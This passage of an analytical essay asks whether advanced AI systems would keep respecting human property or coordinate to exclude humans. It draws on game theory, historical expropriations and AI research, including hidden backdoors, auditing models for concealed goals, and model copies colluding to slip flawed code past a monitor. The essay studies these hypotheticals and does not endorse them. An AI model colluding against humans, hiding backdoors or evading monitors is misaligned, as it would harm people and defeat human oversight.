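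A statute can also spare the excluders from recruiting in secret, because when a law is published, everyone can learn at once where the new line is and that others know it too. The clarity that makes legal personality a good focal point would then help its opponents replace it. Constitutions slow this down by requiring large majorities, and people who lose their rights in one country may keep them in another, as did many Jews who escaped in time and could own property again abroad. These safeguards work only if the strongest parties disagree with one another or still obey the courts.

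### What equal legal standing leaves out

Humans could lose a lot even if nobody moved the line. The convention forbids taking property without consent or compensation, so it allows a forced sale at a fair price. In 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court let the city of New London, Connecticut, take Susette Kelo's house for a private development as long as the city paid her. AI systems could force humans off valuable land in the same way. The humans would have money, but they might not find anywhere else to live.

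Taxes can have a similar effect more slowly. If an owner spends all the income from her property on living costs, a tax of 2 percent a year on its value will take half of it in about 34 years. There is no obvious rate at which a tax becomes theft, so by Hoffman and colleagues' reasoning, AI systems would find it hard to enforce a maximum rate together. "The same rate for every owner" would be a clearer rule. It would stop a special tax on humans but not a heavy tax on farmland, which AI systems could pay easily because they don't need food.

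Competition could impoverish humans without any change in the law. When power looms spread through Britain in the early nineteenth century, handloom weavers' earnings collapsed even though nobody confiscated their looms. Humans with savings would be better placed than the weavers, since they could own shares in the companies that replaced them. But they would still have to buy food, land and electricity in markets where AI systems could outbid them. If a woman's savings doubled while her rent rose tenfold, she could afford less housing even though nobody had taken her property.

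Legal personality also doesn't include a vote. Companies cannot vote, and in most countries foreign residents can own a house but cannot vote in national elections. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems, like companies, could do without political rights because trade requires only property, contracts and courts. Humans who lost political control might live comfortably on those terms for a long time, as Hanson's retired emigrants do. But they would depend on laws made by others and have no vote the next time the definition of a legal person changed.

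## A line around capable agents

A line around all legal persons would last only if AI systems kept accepting a list of owners that humans wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that they would. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a city whose founding law gives ordinary mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice decide by running over a board with options written on it, and the law requires the human residents to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot say when the arrangement would collapse or what would replace it, but they expect the humans to end up with almost all the power.

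Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two AI systems dividing up the world would have to bargain with each other because each could harm the other. The systems would not have to agree that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who could not put up much of a fight. If one system took human property, the other would learn no more about its own safety than a farmer's neighbours learn about theirs when he collects eggs from his hens. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people never respected the property of dodos, and that the laws protecting pets and ecosystems follow human tastes.

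One objection is that nobody ever expected a hen to keep her eggs, whereas humans would start out as owners, and AI systems might have paid them rent for decades. If one system suddenly stopped paying, the others would have to work out why. The mouse city partly answers this objection, since the mice also start out as legal owners. But it has only two kinds of resident, and in an economy with many kinds of AI system, someone would have to decide how much ability an owner needs.

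### How able is able enough?

Ability is a matter of degree, so a rule that protects "capable" owners must set a threshold. Hoffman and colleagues' model predicts that if punishing a thief alone is dangerous, the threshold will rise and expose owners who were once above it. A weak AI system therefore has good reason to oppose such a rule, even if the system meets the threshold at first.

The systems would also have to agree on which abilities count. Guive points out that scores on different tests of mental ability correlate in AI systems, as they do in people, but in a different pattern. In January 2026 he noted that systems able to solve olympiad mathematics problems still struggled to book a flight. Newer systems may book flights more easily, but one that is excellent at engineering could still be mediocre at negotiating. Each system would prefer the test on which it did best. The League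 of Nations' test of readiness for independence was similarly open to argument, and the strongest states mostly decided who passed.

Even on a single scale, the leaders change quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

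These figures support Guive's claim that strong AI systems would expect stronger ones to replace them. But a system that lost the lead after seven weeks could keep everything it had earned, or use its savings to upgrade. Some changes of leader may just be a company replacing its own model. A model that falls to second place is usually still close to the leader, so it might remain well above any line that excluded humans.

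A published score could make the threshold easier to enforce. If every AI system accepted Epoch's figure, none would have to guess what the others thought of a victim's ability, just as Hoffman and colleagues' students could all read the same thermometer. The score would not have to be accurate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 161.0. Epoch's uncertainty range for each is about 158 to 170, so nobody can be sure which is better, but a threshold of 161.1 would still clearly separate them.

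But the system on the wrong side of that line would immediately argue for a different index. The others would also have to decide whether the line should move as AI improves. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, ahead of its rivals. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had scored 151. A line fixed at 150 would have let in more and more AI systems, while humans stayed where they were. Few systems would want to invest if the line instead moved with the leader and protected only systems within five points of the leader's score. Under that rule, GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.7 in December 2025, would have lost its protection when GPT-5.5 Pro arrived four months later.

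A threshold could also survive if no owner was near it. Suppose every human scores below 30 on some test of ability, every AI system scores above 60, and nobody's estimate is off by more than 10. A line at 45 would then cause no disputes, because everyone would place every human below it and every AI system above it. The date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked for the same reason. In practice, this ability threshold would be a line around AI systems alone.

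Whether such a gap would exist depends on what kinds of AI system there are. Small, cheap systems for repetitive work could be less able than humans at most things, and they would then fill the gap. Guive thinks a wide mix of abilities would make the capable-agents line harder to use.

### Can this owner prove that it will keep an agreement?

If AI systems can inspect each other's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, they could use a yes-or-no test instead of scores. They would protect only owners that can prove they will keep their agreements.

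In "Program Equilibrium" (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied an idealised version of this test, in which each player hands their decision to a computer program that can read the other player's program. Suppose two AI systems face Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, in which each gets 3,000 if both keep the peace and 1,000 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5,000.

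Now each system submits a program that keeps the peace if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. Because the two programs match, both systems get 3,000. If one system secretly submits a program that attacks, the other's program detects the difference and attacks too, and the system that cheated gets 1,000. Neither system can gain by changing its program alone, so the peace doesn't depend on a court, reputation or future dealings between them.

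This program is fragile because a single extra space in the other's code would make it attack. Caspar Oesterheld described a sturdier one in "Robust Program Equilibrium" (2019). In a small share of cases, say 5 percent, it keeps the peace without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent would respond to it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until a simulated program happens to keep the peace without running another simulation. That takes about 20 steps on average. Every program further up the chain then copies that choice, so both keep the peace. Against this program, one that always attacks would get 5,000 in 5 percent of cases and 1,000 in the rest, an average of 1,200.

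Humans could not take part directly, because they cannot print out their own source code. The first program would attack a human even if she were honest and well armed, because it tests only whether it can read her source code.

Proof of this kind would also weaken Guive's main argument. If AI systems can bind themselves with programs, they can agree to rob humans, divide the proceeds and never rob one another, and each can check that the others will comply. No AI system would then risk being robbed next, so even a small amount of human property would be worth taking. Guive accepts that AI systems without coordination problems would have no reason to preserve property rights. His argument depends on AI systems still having to predict one another's behaviour from their past actions.

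### How well could AI systems check each other?

Tennenholtz's programs are a few lines long, whereas a modern AI system is a neural network of billions of numbers called weights. Nobody can tell what the network will do next year by reading its weights. Guive compares such networks to brains, and doubts that sharing weights would give AI systems a clear advantage over humans, whose brains can also be scanned. This seems too pessimistic, because someone with a system's weights can run a copy of it through thousands of temptations to cheat and see how often it does, which no brain scan allows.

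A dishonest designer might still be able to build an AI system that passes every inspection and then breaks its promise when it receives a particular message. In "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can give it a secret trigger that no practical test of its behaviour would find. For some simple kinds of network, even an inspector with the complete model and its training data could not find it.

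Inspectors have done better against less carefully hidden flaws. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. If rivals inspected each other's models, the inspected party would have to hand over the weights and training data, and it could doctor the data first.

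An AI agent might withhold its weights because a rival could use them to copy it, study its weaknesses and learn the worst terms it would accept. The rival would also need to confirm that the weights it inspected belonged to the running system, and that no other copy was working elsewhere under different instructions.

Two systems could instead build a third, which Guive calls a treaty bot, to enforce their agreement. He finds this the most interesting of the proposals, but he thinks the bot could contain a back door and the less skilled builder might be unable to inspect it properly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI systems could redesign themselves to be easier to read. They admit this would take a lot of effort but think the gains from guaranteed agreements would be enormous.

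Neural networks are hard to read now, but that is weak evidence about what much more capable systems could do. Those systems might build enforcers from short, checkable code rather than from networks like themselves. Unless they get close to proof, though, the yes-or-no test becomes a threshold again. If an inspection leaves an AI system 97 percent sure that another will keep its word, the systems have to decide whether 97 percent is enough, and two inspectors may reach different figures.

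The test would also exclude many AI systems. Suppose AI systems that can pass it own 60 percent of all wealth, AI systems that cannot pass own 39 percent, and humans own 1 percent. If the systems that pass declared that only owners who pass have rights, they would gain 1 percent from humans and make enemies of the systems that own 39 percent. They could rob those systems too, but that would be a war against a large part of the economy. They could avoid the war by recognizing the rights of all AI systems and excluding only humans.

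### Could humans pass in some other way?

People have always made agreements without knowing each other's intentions for certain. A borrower who cannot prove her honesty can put up her house as collateral, and a buyer can leave his money with a third party until the goods arrive. A human and an AI system could make similar arrangements, as long as somebody reliable held the deposit.

Humans might also act through an AI system that can pass the inspection. A woman could place her shares in a trust run by such a system, and other AI systems could check that the trust would keep its promises. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that, even if a natural class of minds can recognise and reject swindlers, humans are extremely unlikely to belong to it. She could hire a second AI system to inspect the first, but that would not help if the two shared an interest in cheating her.

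Filan suggested on AXRP that the next great advance in coordination might be the ability to simulate a partner accurately. Guive agreed that this would be useful, saying that before starting a business with someone, he would like to simulate them in a thousand situations to see whether they would commit fraud. He thought this could work for humans too, through digital emulations of their brains or models trained on data about them. Such a simulation might be good enough for an ordinary contract, although it would only predict what a human would do, whereas one of Tennenholtz's programs commits its owner to act.

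It is also unclear why people should have to prove anything to keep what they own. A strong AI system needs proof that another strong system will keep its promises, because a broken promise could ruin it. A retired schoolteacher could do it much less harm. Her weakness removes one reason to exclude her, although it does not give the AI system a reason to protect her.

### Amazon and the ice-cream seller

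Guive's favourite example of a large gap in ability is the one between Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon coordinates hundreds of thousands of people with software and corporate structures that the man might not understand even after ten years of lessons, yet it does not take his cart. Guive concludes that parties who started out in the same system of property can share the rights that both understand, even if one also uses far more complicated rights.

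The example shows that parties do not need equal skill to respect each other's property. It is weaker evidence about the AI systems in question, which would have no police force above them. If Amazon sent people to seize the cart, the police could stop them, because Amazon is not stronger than the government. The people who run Amazon are also human beings who depend on the same courts as the cart's owner and may have relatives with small businesses.

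Some conquered groups kept property even though they had shared no government with their conquerors. Guive pointed out that members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and that the Mexican city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. The rulers of Hyderabad, in India, kept their lands and titles under British rule and lost them only in 1948, after independence. But Tlaxcala had fought on the Spanish side, and as Guive explained, the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because people already accepted them as rulers. Conquerors who needed local allies had a reason to leave them some property, but AI systems that could run everything themselves would not have that reason.

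Filan accepted that the ice-cream seller is good evidence that most differences in sophistication do not matter, but he did not think it showed that none ever would. Humans can use language, contracts and companies, and other animals cannot. He argued that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had already found every advance of that size. Guive replied that there might be several more. A system that had made the first could then worry about being left behind by the second, and AI systems that had made neither might still do useful work. Both kinds of system could therefore fear being the next group excluded.

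### Why don't people trade with ants?

Humans have never given ants property rights, and many writers expect AI systems to see humans in a similar way. Katja Grace has argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, for example, if someone could explain the job and the pay. Guive added that he would happily give mosquitoes artificial blood if they agreed to leave him alone. Since AI systems can talk to humans, he does not think the comparison is very informative.

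Filan thought the comparison with ants was more informative than Grace did. The most valuable deals between AI systems might involve ideas as far beyond humans as a joint-stock company is beyond an ant. Humans could still understand simple jobs like sweeping a floor, but explaining anything more useful might be too laborious for AI systems. Even if Grace is right about trade, owners who can discuss a trade can still be robbed, as when colonists in Tasmania took land from people they could communicate with.

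Filan then said that pigs cannot understand a mortgage but do in some sense understand not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. Guive answered that animals do not respect the rule either. Wild hogs and cattle sometimes kill people, and he suspected that chickens would too if they were the size of dinosaurs. He thought many more people might be vegetarian in a world where no animal attacked another.

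Filan replied that this was the wrong kind of reciprocity, because by Guive's own logic people should spare pigs in the hope that future AI systems will spare people, whatever pigs do to each other. Guive said that most people have never thought about how future AI might judge them, whereas AI systems will know that others are coming after them. He also said that perhaps he should become a vegetarian again.

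People who work on the risks of AI have certainly thought about the argument about precedent. Filan's impression was that a larger share of them are vegetarian than in the general population, but that most are not. This evidence is informal, and one person's diet has almost no effect on what future AI systems expect, whereas a strong AI system's treatment of humans might be much more visible. Still, the example counts against Guive's view, because these people understand the argument and mostly do not act on it.

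### Critch on stealing from the weak

The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch has tried to extend the case against stealing to every kind of successful civilisation in the universe. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), he imagines asking members of all these civilisations whether stealing is good or bad. They cannot communicate, and they all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. Critch argues that they would choose "bad", because a civilisation needs stable control over resources to carry out its plans, and this argument is short enough for very different minds to find. The argument for "good" requires special circumstances, so nobody could expect the others to think of it.

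The rule's weak point for humans is its definition of stealing, which covers only taking from capable agents. Critch defines stealing as taking resources without permission from an agent "capable of mutual coordination", in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. He deliberately leaves out stable predation and parasitism, so a farmer who collects eggs is not stealing from the hen. An AI system that robbed humans could say that humans were not capable of coordinating with it, or that nobody expected them to keep their property any longer.

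Critch lists it as bad to irrevocably exclude a class, such as humans or AIs, from the possible partners in coordination. He thinks civilisations that forbid theft among themselves but steal from outsiders already recognise the rule against theft and apply it too narrowly, because groups can trade and cooperate just as individuals can. A commenter replied that such a civilisation would see two separate questions, and would expect the common answers to be that stealing from members is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch disagreed, but he suspected that most would call stealing from outsiders the lesser wrong.

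Another commenter, who uses AI agents to write software, described routinely shutting them down and reclaiming their resources. A civilisation of such agents, all serving one central intelligence, might never think of theft as a moral question. Critch's rule may therefore be obvious only to civilisations whose members have separate goals, which are also the only ones that need a convention about property.

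One reader could see why parties within a few orders of magnitude of each other in power would respect each other's boundaries, especially if they could communicate or change their strategies in response. The reader wanted a stronger reason to extend this to grass. The reply was that grass might still get some protection, though much less. That may be enough to stop someone from destroying a meadow for no reason, but people still clear meadows to build houses.

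Critch separates recognising a rule from following it. A civilisation can know that "stealing is bad" is the answer everyone would give and steal anyway, and he accepts that it may benefit from doing so. His argument could help AI systems find a common rule if they wanted one that included humans. It does less to give them a reason to want one, since AI systems that can already make reliable agreements with each other would lose little by leaving humans out.

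## A line around AI systems alone

A rule that protected only AI systems would exclude humans as surely as a test of ability would. But it would depend on whether an owner is an AI system rather than on how well the owner performs, so it would have no threshold that could shift. An AI system would keep its protection even if it dropped to fiftieth place on an index.

This makes the line hard for Guive to argue against, because the weaker AI systems he relies on would be on the same side as the strongest. The line also resembles those that allowed groups to be excluded with little downside in the past, because the test is clear and no AI system could cross it by growing old or poor.

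AI systems would still differ in ways that are easy to see, such as their developer, name and version number. Whether OpenAI built a system is as much a yes-or-no question as whether it is an AI. A system that helped to rob humans might therefore worry that the next line would be drawn between developers. But that worry might protect different developers' systems only from one another, just as three strong parties in the earlier example could safely rob a very weak fourth.

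### The exchange under *The Problem*

In August 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, posted *The Problem*, an introduction to the danger of extinction from AI, on LessWrong. *The Problem* argues that power and resources help with almost any goal, so powerful AI systems would come into conflict with humans over them. In the comments, Roko Mijic objected that no single system would be able to take everything, because he expected dozens or hundreds of designs working in a vast number of competing firms. In his example, a cat-food company that tried to conquer the world to make as much cat food as it liked would lose customers to rivals testing new flavours, and the police would stop the coup.

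Mijic argued that theft and murder destroy much more than the culprits gain, so AI systems would want laws against both. He accepted that they might adopt a property system that treated humans like farm animals, and that such a system could last. But he thought it would be very hard to reach in small steps from the present one. He expected property rights to include as many owners as possible, because a property system spreads by attracting users, as Bitcoin did.

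The comparison with Bitcoin works only if new owners add something. Someone who starts using Bitcoin brings her money and business to the network. A retired human's wealth would already be inside the AI systems' economy, and it would stay there if they took it from her. Bitcoin is also open to everyone partly because the network checks a digital key, not the person holding it. Where governments have linked keys to people, they have been able to exclude those people. Since 2018, for example, the U.S. Treasury has published Bitcoin addresses that Americans may not deal with.

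Another commenter replied that groups often take property from weaker groups. Secure property benefits almost everyone, but a group can do better by writing the rules in its own favour. To do this, it needs enough strength and a marker that lets its members act together against outsiders without turning on one another. The commenter's main example was American slavery, and the difference between humans and AI systems looked like such a marker.

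Mijic answered that this misunderstood how groups coordinate. White Germans fought white Englishmen who hardly differed from them, and both sides looked for allies among more distant peoples. He also compared collusion among AI firms to a theory that the world's lawyers and accountants will one day write a huge contract that gives them everything. In practice, he said, they overcharge a little, which is safer and easier to arrange. A critic pointed out that lawyers would be more dangerous if they outnumbered everyone else by millions, thought faster and had military supremacy. Mijic said that lawyers were not about to dispossess green-eyed people born in January either. The reply was that nobody would think of that conspiracy, whereas AI systems ganging up on humans was a fairly natural Schelling point.

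The German and English example shows that people do not always fight along the most visible line, but people can form an alliance across a line without removing it. In 1913 South Africa barred black people from buying land outside reserves that covered about 7 percent of the country. A few years later thousands of them were working for the British army in France, on the same side as the white South Africans who had passed the law. Humans could likewise be useful allies in a quarrel between AI systems and still have no secure property.

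One commenter doubted that there would be so many separate parties. If most AI systems were copies of a few models that secretly shared the same goals, the copies might collude because none of them would care which copy benefited. Mijic thought people could identify the colluding models and shut them out of the economy. That might work while humans still decided who could take part in it.

### Why humans against AI systems?

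Guive answers the same objection in his essay. He points out that most ways of dividing the world, even natural ones, don't lead to war, and that wars seldom aim at extermination. He attributes wars of extermination to irrational ideology, as in the Holocaust, or to forces that a group built as a deterrent and then used to keep its threats credible.

However, a natural division can shape property law without causing a war. Under English common law, a married woman's wages and movable goods belonged to her husband. Parliament let wives keep their wages in 1870 and gave them nearly the same property rights as unmarried women in 1882. Men and women did not fight a war over this, and husbands and wives lived together throughout. If AI systems were as strong as these writers imagine, humans might also lose their property without a war.

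Guive also asks why the coalitions should be humans against AI systems, when mixed groups could oppose each other. Once humans no longer work, rival groups might consist entirely of AI systems. He thinks the danger is greatest if a separate and very powerful society of AI systems suddenly meets human society, and smaller if many kinds of AI system develop gradually inside organisations that also include humans. He adds that today's systems do not seem to belong to an alien culture, and that the values of most leading models are much closer to his own than the average person's are.

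That last point is a personal impression of systems whose developers trained them to behave well. Guive told AXRP that he expects the values of AI systems to drift as developers make and copy new generations, and that property rights matter mainly after that happens. So the values of current models are weak evidence about the later systems his argument is about. Mixed organisations are a better reason for hope, provided that the AI systems in them depend on particular humans and could not replace them.

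His remaining reply is that humans would create the division themselves by denying AI systems rights. Slaves who rebelled often killed free people indiscriminately, and after Haiti won independence in 1804, its ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French who remained there. If every AI system is property and every human is a possible owner, it is obvious in advance that a revolt would set AI systems against humans.

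Haiti is a closer parallel than Guive suggests. In the constitution of 1805, people who had themselves been property barred white men, their former masters' group, from owning property in the country. But Dessalines had spared Polish soldiers who deserted from the French army, and the constitution let naturalised Poles and Germans own property. The Haitians took account of what people had done as well as their colour. This is mildly encouraging for humans who treat AI systems well, although the exceptions covered only a few hundred people.

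Granting AI systems rights would remove their grievance but might not make the line between them and humans less obvious. American lawmakers kept using the racial line for a century after they abolished slavery. A law that gives AI systems rights may also have to define what counts as an AI system. Delaware's draft bill would make each AI-run company tell its business partners that it was autonomous, which would help customers but would also give AI systems a list of one another. Letting humans and AI systems own companies on the same terms, without declaring which they were, would fit Guive's aim better.

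### Who would count as an AI system?

People are easy to tell apart from AI systems, but it is harder to say who owns the money when a chatbot shops for someone. Suppose a woman gives her chatbot $500 to spend for her, and another AI system cheats it out of the money. This breaks the AI systems' rule if the rule protects whoever holds the money, but not if it protects only money that an AI system can spend for its own purposes. Under the second rule, other systems would have to find out whom the chatbot was working for before they knew whether to punish anyone.

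Part of an AI system's wages could also belong to humans. On AXRP, Guive suggested a compromise in which a developer would own part of each AI system it made and collect that share of the system's earnings. If the developer's shareholders were human, every payment would be a transfer across the line. A system that paid them a tenth of its wages could raise its income by 11 percent if it stopped paying.

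Guive thinks the first AI systems will be fairly easy to train to hand over their wages willingly, and such systems would presumably oppose a rule that excluded humans. Filan objected that if developers can do this, they can train AI systems to do whatever they want, and property rights are no longer what keeps humans safe. Guive agreed that his proposal would be pointless if developers could be sure they would always be able to do this.

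Owning companies jointly with AI systems may not protect human shareholders, even though such companies seem harder to divide. Suppose AI investors own 70 percent of a robot factory and humans own 30 percent. AI systems could cancel the human shares without touching the machines, and an investor with 7 percent of the company would then own 10 percent. The United States did something similar during the First World War, when it took over the 80 percent of the drug company Merck & Co. that belonged to the Merck family's German branch. It left the business running and auctioned the shares in 1919.

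Layers of funds could hide human owners better than a single company could. A pension fund run by an AI system might have human and AI members, and it might own part of another fund with its own mix of members. AI systems would then need either a threshold for how much human ownership made a fund count as human-owned, or records that traced every asset to its final owner.

It is unclear whether "AI" would include emulated human minds, which would be working copies of people's brains running on computers. Filan told Guive he would consider an emulation human, and Guive pointed out that it would have many of the same advantages as an AI system. It would be much easier to copy and upgrade than a living brain. AI systems would include emulations if they classified owners by what they run on, but not if they classified them by where their minds came from. A model trained to imitate one particular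 person would also be hard to classify.

Unclear cases like these would mostly endanger the people whose status was unclear, as Virginia's changing definition of a white person did. An argument over emulations would not help a farmer with an ordinary brain. She might try to cross the line by having herself emulated and leaving her land to the copy, if the AI systems accepted the copy. But the AI systems would have no reason to fear ending up on her side of the line, since none of them could become a human farmer.

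A human victim may go unprotected even when witnesses sometimes mistake her for an AI system. Suppose two AI systems see a theft and each checks whether the victim was an AI system. They want to punish the thief only if it was, but each check has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong. If humans are the victims in a tenth of all thefts, a witness that finds a human victim can infer a 34 percent chance that the other found an AI victim. With the payoffs used earlier, it needs to be 67 percent sure that the other will punish, so it does nothing, and the convention of punishing only thefts from AI systems survives.

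If humans are the victims in only one theft in a hundred, most findings of a human victim are mistakes. A witness who finds a human victim should then think it 81 percent likely that the other witness found an AI victim, so it punishes too. Thieves who rob humans get punished because witnesses can't rely on each other to have noticed who the victim was. This calculation applies Hoffman and colleagues' model of shared punishment to a case they did not consider. The result is fragile. If the checks were wrong only 0.1 percent of the time, the figure would fall from 81 to 9 percent. Thieves would also learn to seek out humans, who would then make up a larger share of victims. And if the AI systems announced a seizure of all human property, witnesses would not need to check who the victims were.

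### Do language models favour one another?

Experiments with current language models give some evidence about whether AI systems would treat one another as a group. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model acting as somebody's assistant prefers things that another model has described. The study used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each described once by a human and once by each of five models. The same five models then chose between the human's description and a model's. They saw each pair in both orders, because some of them tend to pick whichever comes first.

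People chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 36 percent of the time, while the five models chose them 77 to 95 percent of the time. For the older GPT-3.5, the figures were 29 percent for people and 55 to 76 percent for models. The gap was weaker evidence of bias for scientific papers. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that used some different models, reported that human judges also preferred GPT-4's abstracts 60 percent of the time, so the models may simply have been choosing the better summary. Those judges were a small group of research assistants, and the researchers called the comparison preliminary.

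Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the published data to test whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. Some models write text that every model likes, and some choose AI-written text more often than others do. After allowing for both, Żatuchin found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.6). A difference of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he acknowledges that the question bears on his business.

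A taste shared by models from different developers comes closer to supporting a line around all AI systems than a preference for one's own copies does. If models strongly favoured their own family, they would have more reason to expect a second line between families, and Guive's warning about being next would be stronger. The evidence for such favouritism is mixed. Żatuchin found no sign that the two OpenAI models favoured each other, but he cites studies in which models grading other models' answers gave related models 3 to 12 extra points.

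These experiments tested how five models, all from 2024 or earlier, responded to writing style. The models did not know who had written each description and were not told that a human would lose a sale. A woman who had a chatbot write her advertisement would get the same advantage as an AI seller. Laurito and colleagues therefore expect models to favour both AI systems and humans who use AI. In their earlier paper, they warn that paying for such help could become a kind of tax on taking part in the market. That could make humans poorer, but it would not take away anything they already owned.

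### Can groups of models form a convention, and can a minority change it?

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli studied groups of at least two dozen language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2025. In each round, two models from a group each picked a name from the same list without talking. They earned points if their picks matched and lost points if they didn't. Each model remembered only its own recent rounds and did not know that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a single name, much as A and B settled on Luigi's.

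Some names won more often than others even when the individual models had no initial preference among them. A developer who tested one model alone could therefore miss which convention a group would adopt. The researchers also added models that always used a different name, and a small minority of these could sometimes get the whole group to switch to that name. In similar experiments with people, overturning a convention took about 25 percent of the group, although studies outside the laboratory have suggested anything from 0.3 to 40 percent.

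Critics said the models might have been repeating what they had read about such games, and that the rules made it trivial for a model to stick with a name that had already worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that these rules are a standard part of the game, and that they do not explain why unbiased models collectively favoured some names or why small minorities could overturn an established one.

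A stubborn minority of AI systems could help humans. Developers could train some systems to punish every theft from a human, whatever the other systems did, and those systems might hold the wider rule in place. But another minority might insist just as stubbornly on excluding humans. The stakes would also be higher than in the experiment, where it made no difference to the models which name won, and a model that insisted on its own name lost only a few points. Property would give the strongest systems a reason to resist, and a minority that confronted them could lose everything it had. The experiment also had no outsider whom a name could exclude, so it shows that models can converge on a convention, but not that they would converge on one that excludes humans.

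To rob humans without warning, AI systems might have to agree on a plan without discussing it. Testing whether models find the same focal points as people is difficult because their training data includes Schelling's puzzles. A model that picks the clock at Grand Central Station as a meeting place may only be repeating a famous answer.

Olli Järviniemi avoided this problem in "Subversion via Focal Points" (2025) by giving models a task with no famous answer. Two separate copies of a model wrote instructions, one for a programmer and the other for a monitor that checked programs for hidden flaws. The copies had to get one flawed program past the monitor while it caught all the others, so both had to choose the same secret signal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, usually failed because its copies chose different signals, though they sometimes agreed on one that was not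 obvious.

Newer models may do better. But Järviniemi told the models to collude and tested copies of the same model, so his results do not show whether AI systems with different developers and different interests would collude on their own. The task was also harder in one respect than agreeing to exclude humans, because the copies had to settle on a signal from countless possibilities, whereas the distinction between humans and AI systems is already available to every model.
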